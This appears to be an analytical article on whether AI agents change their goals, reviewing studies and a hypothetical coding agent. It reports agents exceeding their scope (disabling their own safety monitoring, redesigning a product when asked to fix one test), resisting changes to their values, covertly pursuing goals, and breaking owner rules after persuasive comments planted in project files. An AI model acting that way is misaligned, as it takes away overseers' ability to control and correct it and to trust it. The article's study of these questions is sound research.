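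Saebo and colleagues conclude that the models abandon rules more readily when the rules conflict with strongly held values. The agents may have learnt in training to protect privacy and security. If so, they were following a goal that the model's developer probably intended but the project's owner did not. The ISO/IEC definition doesn't specify whose intention matters, so it doesn't resolve this disagreement.

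Another plausible explanation is that the agents misread the comments. The strongest comments had official-looking headings and said that new rules were "effective immediately", so an agent could reasonably have taken them for a more recent instruction from the same organisation. To distinguish between the two explanations, researchers could have the owner confirm that the original rule still applied. An agent that had misread the comments should then follow the rule again, while one with a strong learnt preference for privacy might not.

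As far as these results show, the agent would not have changed its final goal in either case. The agents generally kept writing the features that people had asked for but broke a rule about how to write them. Some violations may not have been deliberate. GPT-5 mini and Grok also increasingly broke a rule about storing passwords in the code when no comments argued against the rule, but a second check, by another AI model, did not find that they had planned to. Saebo and colleagues think these agents may simply have failed to follow the rule.

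### Long jobs without outside pressure

Researchers designed the trading and coding experiments to push agents off course, whereas *3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that were just doing a long job. The agents built browser games from written specifications, starting with an empty folder. The benchmark contains 108 games, and a typical build took about three to eight hours, depending on the model, and around a thousand model calls. The software also compressed the agent's record of its work several times during a build, which gave the agent many chances to lose track of its task.

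Bai and colleagues divided the logs of each build into quarters and had a language model judge whether sampled actions still served the task, including any changes to it approved during the build. "Goal retention" was 100% for GPT-6 Astra, 99.7% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 96.1% for Kimi K3. On large games, Kimi K3 scored lowest in the first quarter of a build, whereas an agent that gradually drifted from its goal should score lowest in the last quarter.

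Agents were somewhat more likely to depart from their own plans. On large games, the share of GPT-6.1 Sol's actions that followed its original plan fell from 100% to 91.4% in the last quarter, while all of its sampled actions still served the game. In most of these departures, the agent adopted a new instrumental goal, often because someone had approved extra features after it wrote its plan. Most of Kimi K3's real violations were of instructions about how to work, such as starting to write code when asked only to plan. Excluding these violations raises its goal retention to 99.3%. An agent that starts coding too early may have misread or ignored an instruction, but it is still building the game.

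These results are the most relevant to agents in late 2026, because the models are much newer and the jobs are closer to real work. They are reassuring about ordinary long tasks. But nobody tried to distract the agents, so those that never abandoned their games might still be capable of doing so, and the language model that judged them could have missed a subtle change of purpose.

### Have agents already changed their goals?

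Adewumi and colleagues write that agents have recently been observed modifying their goals in real life, citing a 2024 study by Meinke and colleagues. Arike and colleagues describe the same study as showing that models can covertly pursue misaligned goals when people give them a strong goal in the prompt. On that description, the models were pursuing a goal that people had supplied. Hiding what they were doing would be a new instrumental goal, which is worrying but does not show that any model replaced its final goal.

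Arike and colleagues also mention research in which models sometimes tried to prevent changes to their values without being told to. This looks like the behaviour that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted, and it would be a failure of corrigibility. The models were apparently trying to keep their goals, so this is not evidence that they changed them. These values could be ones their developers intended or ones that training produced by accident.

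In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). This was presumably outside the agents' intended domain, but it is less clear whether they changed that domain. If an agent believed that its instructions allowed the action, it had misread the limits of its job, much as a driverless taxi might cross a district border because its map was wrong. If it recognised that the action was outside its job and went ahead anyway, it would be more accurate to say that it changed its domain. OpenAI said that the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence, meaning that the agents were too determined to finish their tasks, but that it did not yet have a satisfying explanation.

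### The coding agent

The thermostat, the driverless taxi and the loitering munition do only what people set them to do, so there is no unexpected behaviour to explain. The coding agent was asked to repair one failing test but redesigned the product. It found the fault before it began to reorganise the code, which is consistent with all four explanations.

The developer could investigate by restoring the old version of the project and running the agent again under different conditions.

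| Explanation | What the developer could try | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Misread instruction | Tell the agent in the middle of the redesign that she wants only the test repaired | It stops redesigning and repairs the test |
| New instrumental goal | Give it a small repair that makes the test pass reliably | It accepts the repair and drops the redesign |
| A goal that was never the intended one | Give new copies of the agent small repairs in unrelated projects | They start redesigning those products too |
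| Changed final goal | Do all of these | It continues the redesign after the test passes and she has told it to stop, while new copies make only the repairs |

No single result would be conclusive. An agent that had acquired a preference for tidy code in training might still stop tidying when the developer told it to, so she could mistake the preference for a misreading of the task. She would also need to see what the agent did without that instruction, and to repeat each trial several times because language models vary from one run to the next.

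Without results from these trials, a misread instruction or a new instrumental goal seems a more likely explanation than a changed final goal. The agents that Bai and colleagues studied almost always kept working on what people had asked for, and those that Saebo and colleagues tested usually kept working on their assigned features even when they broke a rule. The behaviour could also reflect a preference acquired in training, since coding models learn from a lot of code that people have reorganised and improved.

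The developer would need to check separately whether the agent had changed its domain. If it mistook permission to edit every file for permission to redesign the product, it misread its intended domain. But if its log showed that it understood the job as a single repair and then decided to take on the whole product, she would have good evidence that it had changed its domain, even if it was still trying to help her.

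She should also read the comments in the project's files. If one of them argued that the whole product needed rebuilding, the idea may have come from whoever wrote the comment.
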